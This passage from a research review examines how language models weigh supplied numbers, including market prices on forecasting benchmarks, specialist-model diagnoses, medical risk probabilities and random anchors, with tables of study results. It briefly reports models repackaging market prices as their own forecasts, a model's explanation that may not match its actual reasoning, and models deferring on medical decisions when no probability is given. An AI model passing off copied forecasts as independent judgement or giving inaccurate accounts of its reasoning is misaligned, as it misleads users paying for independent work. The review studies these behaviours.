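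Several of the best entries also made forecasts that closely resemble market prices. For one anonymous system, 67% of forecasts were within half a point of the market price. Dominus warns that such resemblance doesn't prove copying or show how a system produced its forecasts. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and a system may have looked up the current price itself.

Some forecasts would match the market price even without copying, because about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%. If the market gives a far-fetched event a 1% chance, any sensible forecaster will give a similar number. There are no comparable runs of the outside systems without the price, so nobody can tell how much of the 67% is due to copying.

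### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* started a public argument involving these scores. The post reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. On market questions, Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgement about new, one-off events. It also cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

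Good Judgment replied later that month in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It pointed out that the institute's post didn't mention GPT-4.5's copying, and argued that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices.

Good Judgment also described a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market. Its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A model's account of its reasoning isn't always accurate, but this is more direct evidence of how a system used prices than a correlation between its forecasts and those prices.

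Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one meeting is weak evidence.

Its stronger example is from 2023, when traders moved sharply towards the view that rate rises were over after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. A system that copies the market will repeat overreactions like this one.

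Superforecasters had the prices too, however. Dominus found that the human survey included prices for all 90 market questions, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." An AI system that uses the prices therefore has no unfair advantage, and both should be judged by how much their forecasts add to the information in the prices.

Cassi scored 5.7 index points above the score for copying the supplied price and 4.3 above the score for copying the due-date price, so copying alone doesn't explain its result, even if it looked up fresh prices. Luck might explain it, because neither Cassi's lead over the due-date price (uncorrected p = 0.004) nor the superforecasters' lead (uncorrected p = 0.017) is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests.

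Dominus thinks it is fair to read these two results without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the human benchmark from the start, although their result comes from only 57 questions. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the leaderboard. The top entry among many is likely to have had some luck, so Cassi's score may still be partly due to luck.

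The institute's claim is about accuracy and Good Judgment's objection is about independence, so both could be right. A buyer who only wants the most accurate number has no reason to mind if a system starts from the market price, but one who can already see that price should pay only for what the system adds.

### Fresh prices and news in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gives models better information than ForecastBench does. Its questions come from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and 76% of the events in the study were sports events. Every model gets the latest prices, the trading volume and the same set of news reports that a separate model found online.

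The models' forecasts generally stayed close to the market but were less extreme. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, seldom gave a probability near 100% even when the market did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 hedged less. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were sometimes slightly above market prices between 50 and 60%, but were well below prices near 100%.

This comparison includes only outcomes that happened. If the models had useful information beyond the price, it would tend to raise their forecasts in these cases, so the figures may understate how much the models hedge.

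Hedging is sometimes reasonable, because a market price can be too extreme. It evidently did GPT-5 little harm. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market, a difference well within the margin of error, and its forecasts were better calibrated than the market's. But Llama 4 Scout scored 0.219, so it would have done much better by repeating the price in its prompt.

A smaller experiment on 100 events tested the prices and the news separately. Models did best with both and worst with neither, but prices alone worked almost as well as both. Adding news mainly made accuracy less variable, and it seemed more useful for politics than for sport or entertainment. The small benefit from news fits the 2024 ForecastBench results, where news articles added nothing once the model had the price. Traders have probably read an article by the time a search tool finds it, so the price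 probably already reflects it.

### Switching the price off in a forecasting agent

A system that does its own research has a better chance of finding something the market has missed. Murphy (2026) tested such a system with and without the market price in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, an April 2026 version of *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The agent uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to run a series of web searches. After each search, it updates a probability and a short written summary of the evidence for and against. It runs this whole process five times per question, and the system averages the results.

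The table shows scores on 200 ForecastBench market questions. They are raw scores on a fairly easy set of questions, so they aren't comparable with Dominus's figures.

| Forecaster | Has the price? | Searches the web? | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct answer | No | No | 67.8 |
| Agent | No | Yes | 77.1 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | Yes | No | 80.4 |
| Price alone | – | – | 81.5 |
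| Agent | Yes | Yes | 84.2 |

The price raised the agent's score by 7.1 points on market questions. On dataset questions, which have no price, the score rose by only 0.2, which is within noise. The agent was 4.4 points worse than the market without the price and 2.7 points better with it. The agent's research therefore seems to have contained information that the price didn't, even though the research was much less accurate on its own. GPT-5, which had the price but couldn't search, scored slightly worse than the price alone, but the difference wasn't significant.

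After Murphy corrected the agent's probabilities for systematic errors, its lead over the price grew to a statistically significant 3.7 points. But in a later version of the paper, the lead is 2.3 points, which is within noise for 200 questions. So the agent may well improve on the price, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

Some of the agent's lead may also come from the supplied price being out of date. The agent could read news up to the due date, but the price in its prompt was from ten days earlier. On Dominus's figures, a fresh price is about 1.3 index points better than the supplied one. Anyone could get that part of the improvement without an agent by looking up the current price.

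Leaked answers are another possible source, because Murphy ran the test after the events had happened. Filters removed most pages written after the due date, but in one of the two rounds a second model still flagged at least one leaked page for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

Murphy also tried moving the agent's average further towards the price when its five attempts disagreed. The best fit used no extra movement, which suggests the agent was already giving the price enough weight in those cases. ForecastBench's simpler models, by contrast, would have done better by matching the price.

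An earlier Cassi entry, listed on the leaderboard as "ensemble_2_crowdadj", was scored on the same questions. The name suggests that it adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's. It scored 82.0, not significantly different from the market price's 81.5. Good Judgment's suspicion was therefore reasonable for that version. The version in the July dispute is newer, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that Cassi has improved how its system gathers and combines information.

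Supplied numbers can also make forecasts worse. For dataset questions, Murphy gave models a historical frequency for each type of question, such as how often economic indicators rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.8 on these questions when it answered directly without the frequency, but only 51.9 with the frequency in its prompt. Using the frequencies themselves as forecasts scored 58.3. A statistical correction afterwards recovered 5 of the points Gemini lost.

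Murphy's explanation is that the frequency wasn't specific to the question and Gemini had no tools for checking it. The full agent could look up better data, and the frequencies made almost no difference to it. Adding a number to a model's prompt can make the model do worse, even if the number is fairly accurate.

### When a model improves on a price

Suppose the price is m, the model answers p, and the correct probability given all the available evidence is q. Compared with copying, the model's answer changes the expected Brier score by

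(p − q)² − (m − q)²

The change is negative, which means the forecast improves, only if q is closer to p than to m. For example, moving from a price of 70% to 80% helps only if the evidence justifies a probability above 75%. Even when the price is too low, a model can make the forecast worse by raising it more than twice as far as it should.

If the price already includes everything the model knows, then q = m and the expected loss is (p − m)². Moving one point away from the price gives an expected loss of 0.0001, while moving 20 points gives 0.04. GPT-4.5's small departures from the price could therefore hardly help or hurt its score, but a large departure needs a specific reason, such as news that came out after the price was recorded.

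Models have a better chance of improving on the market price early on. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, some models beat the market when they forecast long before the outcome, but the market was the most accurate in the last few hours. The paper attributes this to markets reacting faster to breaking news. That explains why late prices are so accurate, but not why the models did worse, since the latest price was in the prompt and they could have roughly matched the market by copying it. The models therefore gave the price too little weight close to the outcome.

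Prices near 50% are harder to interpret. Dominus and *TimeSeek* both found that forecasters compare best with the market there. This may be because models have more to add when traders are unsure, but a forecaster who always answered 50% would show the same pattern, losing nothing to an accurate price of 50% and about 0.20 to an accurate price of 95%. The pattern was much weaker among the 90 entries that at least roughly matched the market, with a gap of 0.013 between the best and worst price ranges instead of 0.035. So a model risks less by disagreeing with a price near 50%, but such a price isn't much of a reason to think the model is right.

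Letting a model change a market price makes the most sense when the price is old, the model can search for newer information and the outcome is still some way off. When none of these is true, the system should probably return the price unchanged. Most real systems fall somewhere in between, and their operators can find out whether the model improves on the supplied prices by scoring both on the same past questions.

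## What models do with a specialist model's output

A market price combines what many traders know, but a specialist model usually uses only one kind of data, such as sensor readings or credit records. A language model that examines the same case might therefore detect something the specialist missed. Kim tested this in fault diagnosis and found that the specialist's output made the language models far more accurate, but most would have been even more accurate if they had copied it. ForecastBench found much the same with market prices.

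### Diagnosing faults in a simulated chemical plant

Kim used seven language models and five datasets. Three datasets contain vibration recordings from bearings, and one comes from a machine that etches metal for computer chips. The main test used the fifth, which comes from a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process. Kim fixed the procedure before applying it to 150 new runs of the simulation, 25 of them normal and 25 with each of five faults.

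For each run, a language model received statistics on 52 plant variables and a description of the possible faults. It had to choose one of the six diagnoses without writing out any reasoning. The specialist model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which Kim had fitted to 300 other runs. The prompt gave the specialist's diagnosis in one line, with no probability and no information about the specialist's accuracy.

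On average, the language models were right in 64.67% of runs on their own and 77.43% with the specialist's label. The specialist alone was right in 83.33%. The label therefore raised the language models' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points but left it 5.9 points below the specialist's (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). A selector oracle, which is right whenever either the language model or the specialist is, would have been right in 92.76%.

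The table shows where those 5.9 points went. It counts each model's diagnosis of each run as one case.

| Who was right alone | Cases | Right after seeing the label | Right if copied from the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 580 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 155 | 295 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 0 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 | 875 |

When the specialist was right and the language model's own diagnosis was wrong, the language models failed to adopt the correct diagnosis in 140 of 295 cases (47%). They switched from a correct diagnosis to the specialist's wrong one in 15 of 99 cases (15%). This suggests that they relied on the specialist too little. When the two disagreed, the specialist was right 75% of the time, but the final diagnosis matched the specialist's only 43% of the time. A language model that couldn't tell which diagnosis was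 right in a given case should have sided with the specialist every time.

The models were somewhat selective, following the specialist much more often when it was right. But nearly all the cases where only the language model was right were normal runs. The specialist raised a false alarm on 14 of the 25 normal runs, while the unaided language models did so 4.6% of the time. Resisting the specialist was therefore often correct on normal runs. A system could try a fixed rule, such as ignoring the specialist's alarm when the language model classifies a run as normal. Kim didn't test such a rule, and it would fail if the language models also classified many faulty runs as normal.

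The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Corrections used | Right answers kept | Accuracy with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 | 78.0% |
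| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 | 84.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate model without the label and the most accurate with it, because it adopted almost everything the specialist suggested. Claude Opus 5.5 apparently ignored the label. It was exactly as accurate as the specialist, so copying every label would not have improved its accuracy, but by ignoring them it missed 15 corrections.

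The prompt may have caused much of the under-reliance. It included the instruction "Use only the evidence and the static reference", and then introduced the specialist's label as "not itself physical evidence". Read literally, this means that a model should disregard the label, and Opus 5.5 may have done so. Kim acknowledges that the second phrase may have led models to discount the label.

Kim had two candidate specialists and chose the one that was more often wrong when a language model was right, because the study needed such cases. The oracle's lead is therefore probably larger than a developer should expect with an ordinary specialist.

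Other set-ups produce the opposite failure. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents that called a search engine, another language model or a program that runs code tended to rely on wrong results, sometimes even while showing signs of doubt. Agents may treat a result they asked for differently from a label that arrives with a warning, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

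### Attempts to improve the combination

Kim repeated the chemical-plant test with three changes.

| Condition | Specialist alone | Language models with label | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 83.3% | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Arbitration instruction | 83.3% | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Same instruction, plus the model's earlier diagnosis | 83.3% | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
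| Different specialist | 84.0% | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

The arbitration instruction described the model's own reading and the specialist's prediction as two fallible sources. The model had to decide which diagnosis the case evidence supported better, without automatically deferring to either source. The instruction prevented nine harmful acceptances but added 21 missed corrections. Overall accuracy fell slightly, within the margin of error.

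The instruction is less neutral than it sounds because it tells the model to use its own reading of the evidence to judge the specialist model. That reading had already led to a wrong answer in the 295 cases where a correction was possible.

Adding Sonnet 5's earlier diagnosis to the prompt lowered its accuracy to 65.3%, from 79.3% with the arbitration instruction alone. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models are less likely to change their first answer when they can see it. But the earlier diagnosis came after the specialist model's in the prompt, so its position may explain part of the effect.

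The other specialist model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The language models again scored almost six points below it, so the problem wasn't specific to the logistic regression.

Kim also ran four of the models at a higher reasoning setting. Their unaided accuracy rose by 5.2 points, but their accuracy with the label rose by only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. They still missed about half of the possible corrections. This was a weak test of reasoning because Opus 5.5 typically used no reasoning tokens even at the high setting, and the prompt still asked for an answer without an explanation.

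More detailed evidence did help the models resist wrong advice in one of the bearing datasets. A damaged bearing vibrates at a frequency that depends on which part is damaged. Kim gave the models either a general summary of the vibrations or a fuller one that listed these frequencies and the strength of the vibration near them. Kim then added a line saying that an engineer suspected a particular fault, which was wrong. Among cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with both summaries, the wrong advice overturned 34% of diagnoses with the general summary and 10% with the fuller one, after subtracting changes that also happened on a plain repeat.

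This fits the explanation that models treat advice as evidence. Merely regrouping the chemical-plant measurements by subsystem, without adding information, made no clear difference.

In another bearing dataset, the fuller summaries almost eliminated missed faults, but they also raised the share of healthy bearings that the unaided models called faulty from 26% to 88%. A developer who tested only whether the models resisted wrong advice wouldn't notice this increase.

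The under-reliance in the chemical-plant test didn't appear consistently elsewhere. Kim compared a language model given a specialist model's label with whichever of the two models did better alone. Across 22 comparisons on two bearing datasets, the combination was clearly worse in three, clearly better in one and not clearly different in 18. In the small chip-making test, the language model abandoned six of 23 correct diagnoses when given an engineer's wrong suspicion, but none when the test was repeated without it.

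### Adding a machine-learning prediction to a loan forecast

In an older experiment on loans, a language model also improved when given a specialist model's prediction but remained less accurate than the specialist model. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, Yang (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to predict whether and when borrowers would repay or default on 10,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub. Yang then used those predictions to calculate the return on each loan.

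The measure of accuracy was R-squared, the share of the variation in returns that the predictions explain. R-squared was low for every method because loan returns are hard to predict.

| Method | R-squared |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with loan, borrower and platform data | 1.96% |
| The same, plus a machine-learning prediction | 2.31% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.76% |
| The same, with a simulated discussion among four experts | 2.84% |
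| Machine learning alone | 3.48% |

Yang wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 was only repeating the machine-learning prediction, and used a *forecast encompassing test* to find out. One forecast encompasses another if the other adds nothing useful to it. The test fits this equation to the actual returns:

return = c + φ × GPT's prediction + (1 − φ) × machine-learning prediction + error

Subtracting the machine-learning prediction from both sides makes it easier to interpret:

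return − machine-learning prediction = c + φ × (GPT's prediction − machine-learning prediction) + error

φ measures whether loans do better than the machine-learning prediction when GPT predicts they will. If GPT's changes were random, φ would be about zero. In the version with four simulated experts, φ was 5.19% and statistically significant. For each point by which GPT's answer differed from the machine-learning prediction, the actual return differed from that prediction by about 0.05 points in the same direction. The best mix would therefore put about 5% of the weight on GPT's answer and 95% on the machine-learning prediction.

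Yang's test supports the conclusion that GPT's final answers contained a little information missing from the machine-learning forecast of returns, but not Yang's stronger conclusion that GPT found this information itself. Without a machine-learning prediction in the prompt, φ was never significantly different from zero. The prediction Yang added to the prompt was about whether and when the borrower would repay, while the comparison forecast came from a separate model that predicted returns directly. GPT may therefore have only passed on useful information from the repayment prediction. φ could also be positive if GPT only toned down forecasts that were too extreme.

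A cleaner test would calculate returns directly from the repayment prediction in the prompt and check whether GPT's answer is more accurate. Newer models might also do better than GPT-3.5. But a lender cares most about whether GPT improves on the specialist model alone, and GPT-3.5 made the forecasts worse.

### Accepting misleading heart-rhythm readings

Smartwatches often measure the pulse by shining light on the skin. Software then turns the reflected signal into a heart rate and a label such as "regular rhythm". A language model that receives only the label can't detect whether the signal was poor.

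Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, tested this with recordings from hospital patients who had both an optical sensor and an electrocardiogram (ECG). The ECG records the heart's electrical activity and is more reliable. They picked 300 recordings in which the optical reading looked regular but the ECG showed an irregular rhythm. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was given only the optical reading and accepted it as trustworthy in all 300 cases. In an earlier round with other patients, GPT-5.5 also accepted every misleading reading, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 94%.

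The researchers chose only misleading readings, so these figures don't show how often models accept wrong readings in normal use. The prompt also contained no sign that the readings were wrong. Among the test recordings with a regular optical reading and a clear ECG result, the ECG agreed about 84% of the time, so accepting the reading was a reasonable guess. But the models were wrong to call it trustworthy without any evidence about its quality.

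The prompt also affected how much the model trusted the readings. In an early version, Guo and colleagues told the model to verify readings that came without reliability information. The model did so, and they had to remove the instruction because it left them with no over-trust to study.

The researchers then gave the model a reliability estimate from a separate program that used only the optical signal. The estimate consisted of a HIGH or LOW label, the probability that reliability was low, and a short explanation. With this estimate, the model corrected 40% of its errors, or 45% when the researchers used a better reliability program. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong HIGH labels, which give the model no reason to change its answer.

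To check that the model was using information about the current patient, the researchers also gave it other patients' reliability estimates. These corrected only 19% of the errors, compared with 45% for the patient's own estimates. So the model wasn't just becoming more cautious whenever it saw a reliability message.

A second test produced the opposite error. The optical readings were correct, but the prompts described a history of severe heart-rhythm problems. With that history, the model rejected all 297 readings it had accepted with a neutral one. Giving the model the right patient's reliability estimate corrected 96% of these errors, and giving it another patient's corrected 74%.

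The results with other patients' estimates roughly match what would happen if the model mostly followed the HIGH or LOW label. About 24% of the recordings that supplied those estimates were truly unreliable and 76% were reliable, close to the 19% and 74% of errors that the estimates corrected. If the model does mostly follow the label, the reliability program largely determines how well the system works, and the language model adds little judgement of its own.

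With the reliability information, the model asked for unnecessary verification of only about 4% of 150 reliable readings that it had previously been willing to use.

### Making decisions from a supplied probability

In medicine, the output is often a decision instead of a diagnosis or forecast. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* tested how models decide whether a patient has a disease when the prompt includes a probability. The models could answer yes or no, or defer.

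The right choice depends on the penalty for each error as well as the probability. Suppose the probability of disease is 30%, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed disease. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for saying yes and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for saying no. If the penalty for deferring is 0.5, deferring is the best option. If it is 0.9, the best answer is yes.

The researchers asked each model for its own probability in a separate conversation, then found the penalties that best explained its decisions. Models often deferred when the prompt contained no probability, and in some settings they did so almost every time. Adding a probability made them decide more often, as if the penalty for deferring had increased.

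Their decisions also became more consistent. The table shows how often a model made the choice that its probability and inferred costs implied.

| Model | No probability in prompt | Reference probability | Model's own earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% |

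The model's own estimate worked almost as well as the reference probability, although it contained no new information about the patient. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having any explicit number in the prompt. But a model can be consistent and still have poor judgement. A model that always defers is perfectly consistent if the penalty for deferring is small, and a model that acts on a wrong probability can be consistent too.

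Supplying a better probability changed how models traded off errors and deferrals, as well as how likely they thought the disease was. If it had changed only their beliefs, the researchers could have predicted the benefit by swapping in the new probability and keeping the inferred costs of errors and deferrals the same. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits, compared with 0.75 when the researchers also used the new inferred costs. A hospital that adds a risk score to a prompt should therefore check whether the system now defers too rarely, even if the score is accurate.

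### Does stating the specialist's uncertainty help?

A label alone omits the specialist model's confidence. Kim's logistic regression calculates a probability for each diagnosis, but the prompt would show the same label whether the top diagnosis had a probability of 51% or 99%. If these probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, a language model should overrule the specialist much more readily at 51% than at 99%.

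In *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a small specialist model's predictions on eight language tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. ChatGPT's average score was 66.7 alone, 78.4 with the predicted labels, and 80.1 with the labels and the specialist's confidence in them. The specialist alone scored 79.9. The models tested are now old.

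With only the label, ChatGPT got exactly the same score as the specialist on seven of the eight tasks, which strongly suggests copying. On the eighth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, ChatGPT scored 77.2 with the label alone and 87.2 when it also saw the specialist's confidence, almost matching the specialist's 87.3. Most of the average gain from adding the confidence came from this task, so the confidence seems to have helped mainly by making ChatGPT defer more where it had deferred too little. With the confidence included, ChatGPT scored slightly above the specialist on six of the other seven tasks and below it on one.

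The results for Llama 2 are harder to interpret. It scored 75.7 with labels alone, 73.9 with confidence added but no worked examples, and 79.1 with confidence and 16 worked examples. Stating the confidence may therefore help only if the model has some guidance on how to use it.

No study seems to have tested this directly with current models in fault diagnosis, lending or medicine. Kim supplied only labels, and the study of medical decisions supplied only probabilities. Guo and colleagues changed the HIGH or LOW label and the probability together, so their results can't show which one mattered.

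A developer can test the effect of adding the probability to the label by running the same past cases with and without the probability, then counting missed corrections and harmful acceptances. This needn't be expensive, since all of Kim's chemical-plant experiments together cost about $152 in model fees.

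## Whether uninformative numbers also pull a model's estimates

A language model may be weighing evidence sensibly when it moves its estimate towards a market price or a specialist model's label, since both contain information. But a number from a wheel of fortune is uninformative, so any pull towards it is an error.

Testing a model with an uninformative number can distinguish anchoring from reasonable use of evidence only if the model can identify the number as uninformative. A clean test therefore uses a number that is obviously irrelevant to the question or that the prompt describes as random.

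### The standard experiment and the anchoring index

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses two procedures from psychology. Its question set, SynAnchors, has 60 questions for the first procedure and 40 for the second.

In the first procedure, the model answers a comparison question and then gives a number. For example, the researchers asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked how many it has. They asked a model each question 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one. In the second procedure, an irrelevant statement comes before the question. In one prompt, a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114 preceded a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms.

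The usual measure for the first procedure is the *anchoring index*:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors for the fjord question are 2,500 and 500, and the median answers are 1,500 and 900. The index is 600/2,000 = 0.3. It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the answers are as far apart as the anchors. The index for the wheel of fortune experiment is 0.36, and Huang and colleagues put the typical range for people at 0.4 to 0.6.

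The index is closely related to the weight of advice. If a model puts weight w on whichever anchor it sees, its answers are

(1 − w) × own estimate + w × high anchor

(1 − w) × own estimate + w × low anchor

Subtracting one from the other removes the model's own estimate and leaves w × (high anchor − low anchor), so the index equals w. The experimenter doesn't need to measure the model's own estimate, and random variation in it can't create false movement. However, the calculation assumes that high and low anchors pull equally hard. Owusu and Feldman found in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* that high anchors pulled harder in the Llama and Qwen models they tested.

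The answer format also affects whether a small pull is visible. Malberg and colleagues compared models' answers with and without a comparison question, but the models had to answer on an 11-point percentage scale. If the steps are 10 points apart, a pull of three points will often leave the answer unchanged.

### Are larger models pulled less?

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. For irrelevant statements, they required a significant change that averaged more than 20% of the original answer. The table shows eight of the models.

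| Model | Mean anchoring index | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

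In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model was anchored on fewer questions. The proportional drop was greater for irrelevant numbers than for comparison questions. We would expect this if larger models are better at identifying irrelevant numbers, such as one from a slot machine in a question about pelicans, but still use "higher or lower than 2,500?" as a hint that the answer is near 2,500.

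The evidence on whether reasoning affects anchoring is weaker. About six of the 40 irrelevant numbers anchored DeepSeek-R1, five anchored GPT-4o and two anchored Qwen3. These counts are small and the models differ, so training could explain the variation as easily as reasoning could.

The measure for irrelevant numbers is also flawed because it ignores direction. If a model answers 8 kg without the slot machine and 6 kg with it, the measure counts this as a 25% change and possibly as anchoring, even though the answer moved away from 114. Some of the models may have been reacting to an odd opening sentence rather than to the number in it. This study's anchoring index has a milder version of the same problem because the researchers took its absolute value.

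Other studies disagree about whether stronger models are anchored less. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), by Lou and Sun, reported persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models. But according to Huang and colleagues, its hints were facts and expert opinions. An expert's opinion is worth taking into account, so a stronger model that moves towards one may be using the evidence well. The two studies can both be right if stronger models give less weight to a number from a slot machine but still give considerable weight to an expert's opinion.

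Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told models playing sellers to exploit anchoring in price negotiations. They found that models with reasoning were less affected. But an opening price isn't uninformative. A buyer can infer something from it about what the seller hopes to get, so being less affected by it isn't automatically better.

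In a pricing test, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for the later GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answer under every anchor. Results like these suggest that developers should test the model they plan to use, because its size or release date is only a rough guide to how much anchors affect it.

### When the prompt describes the number as random

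People who ask "Is it higher or lower than 2,500?" rarely pick 2,500 at random, so a model can reasonably treat the number as a hint. An experiment can account for this by showing the model the same number with two different origins.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether uninformative numbers pull a model's estimates, using 50 factual questions. Each prompt included a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. In one version, the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In the other, the prompt attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". If a model treats numbers as evidence, only the second version should affect its estimates much.

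Jhang names AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin, as the closest earlier work. AnchorBench separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and inserts them into the prompt in several ways. A number might affect a model's estimate in one position but not in another, so a result from a single prompt design can't show whether the number or its presentation shifted the estimate.

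Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, because the answers ranged over very different sizes:

index = ln(answer after high anchor / answer after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

The high anchor was always about 2.25 times the low one. If a model answers 1,320 after the high anchor and 1,080 after the low one, the index is ln(1.22)/ln(2.25), or about 0.25.

For numbers described as random, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so its answers were typically only about 3% higher after the high number than after the low one. But the small model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946. It more or less repeated the number it had just read, even though the prompt attributed that number to a random generator. Qwen3-8B also accepted all 300 misleading heart-rhythm readings in Guo and colleagues' study.

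Qwen3-8B's result is closest to copying. The evidence explanation doesn't fit, because a random number is no evidence, and the result doesn't look much like human anchoring, because people typically move only part of the way toward the number. Even this strong tendency depended on the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197.

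The small indices for the newest models are less impressive than they look. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests. A model that can already answer a question doesn't have to use either the random number or the reliable source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed this check, and neither showed a statistically significant pull towards random numbers. This doesn't rule out a pull, but any average effect was probably small.

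A separate part of the study used recommendations instead of numbers. Models read descriptions of 32 everyday decisions and estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person concerned. In some prompts, one option was the default, which the prompt said was chosen at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. No test found a reliable effect of the random defaults, while the adviser's recommendation shifted every model's estimates by more than 5 percentage points. The models therefore distinguished random defaults from informed recommendations, at least when the prompt explained the difference.

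### Known answers and invented quantities

Famous anchoring experiments appear in many textbooks and probably in language models' training data, so memorisation could distort a test in either direction. It could hide anchoring, because a model that has memorised the true answer can give it regardless of the number in the prompt. It could also create the appearance of anchoring, because a model that recognises the experiment might reproduce the answers expected of people.

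One remedy is to write new questions. Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 generate candidates. People then kept those with answers they could verify, and tested that the models didn't already know the answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) used alternative questions and alternative pairs of anchors, and measured how the anchors changed the probabilities that six open-source models gave to possible answers. Most effects were still in the direction of the anchor, although their size varied a lot between models. So recall of the classic stimuli doesn't explain all the anchoring researchers have found.

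New questions soon become familiar to models. Jhang's 60 questions, 36 from the SynAnchors set and 24 others, were too familiar to GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, went further and made up the quantities, so there was no true answer to remember. The anchoring tests used only gpt-oss-120b. Each type of question came in two versions, one that presented the task as a routine estimation exercise and one that told the model it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias.

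| Type of question | Routine exercise | Described as an anchoring study |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented quantities | 0.951 | 1.010 |

*Median anchoring index, gpt-oss-120b.*

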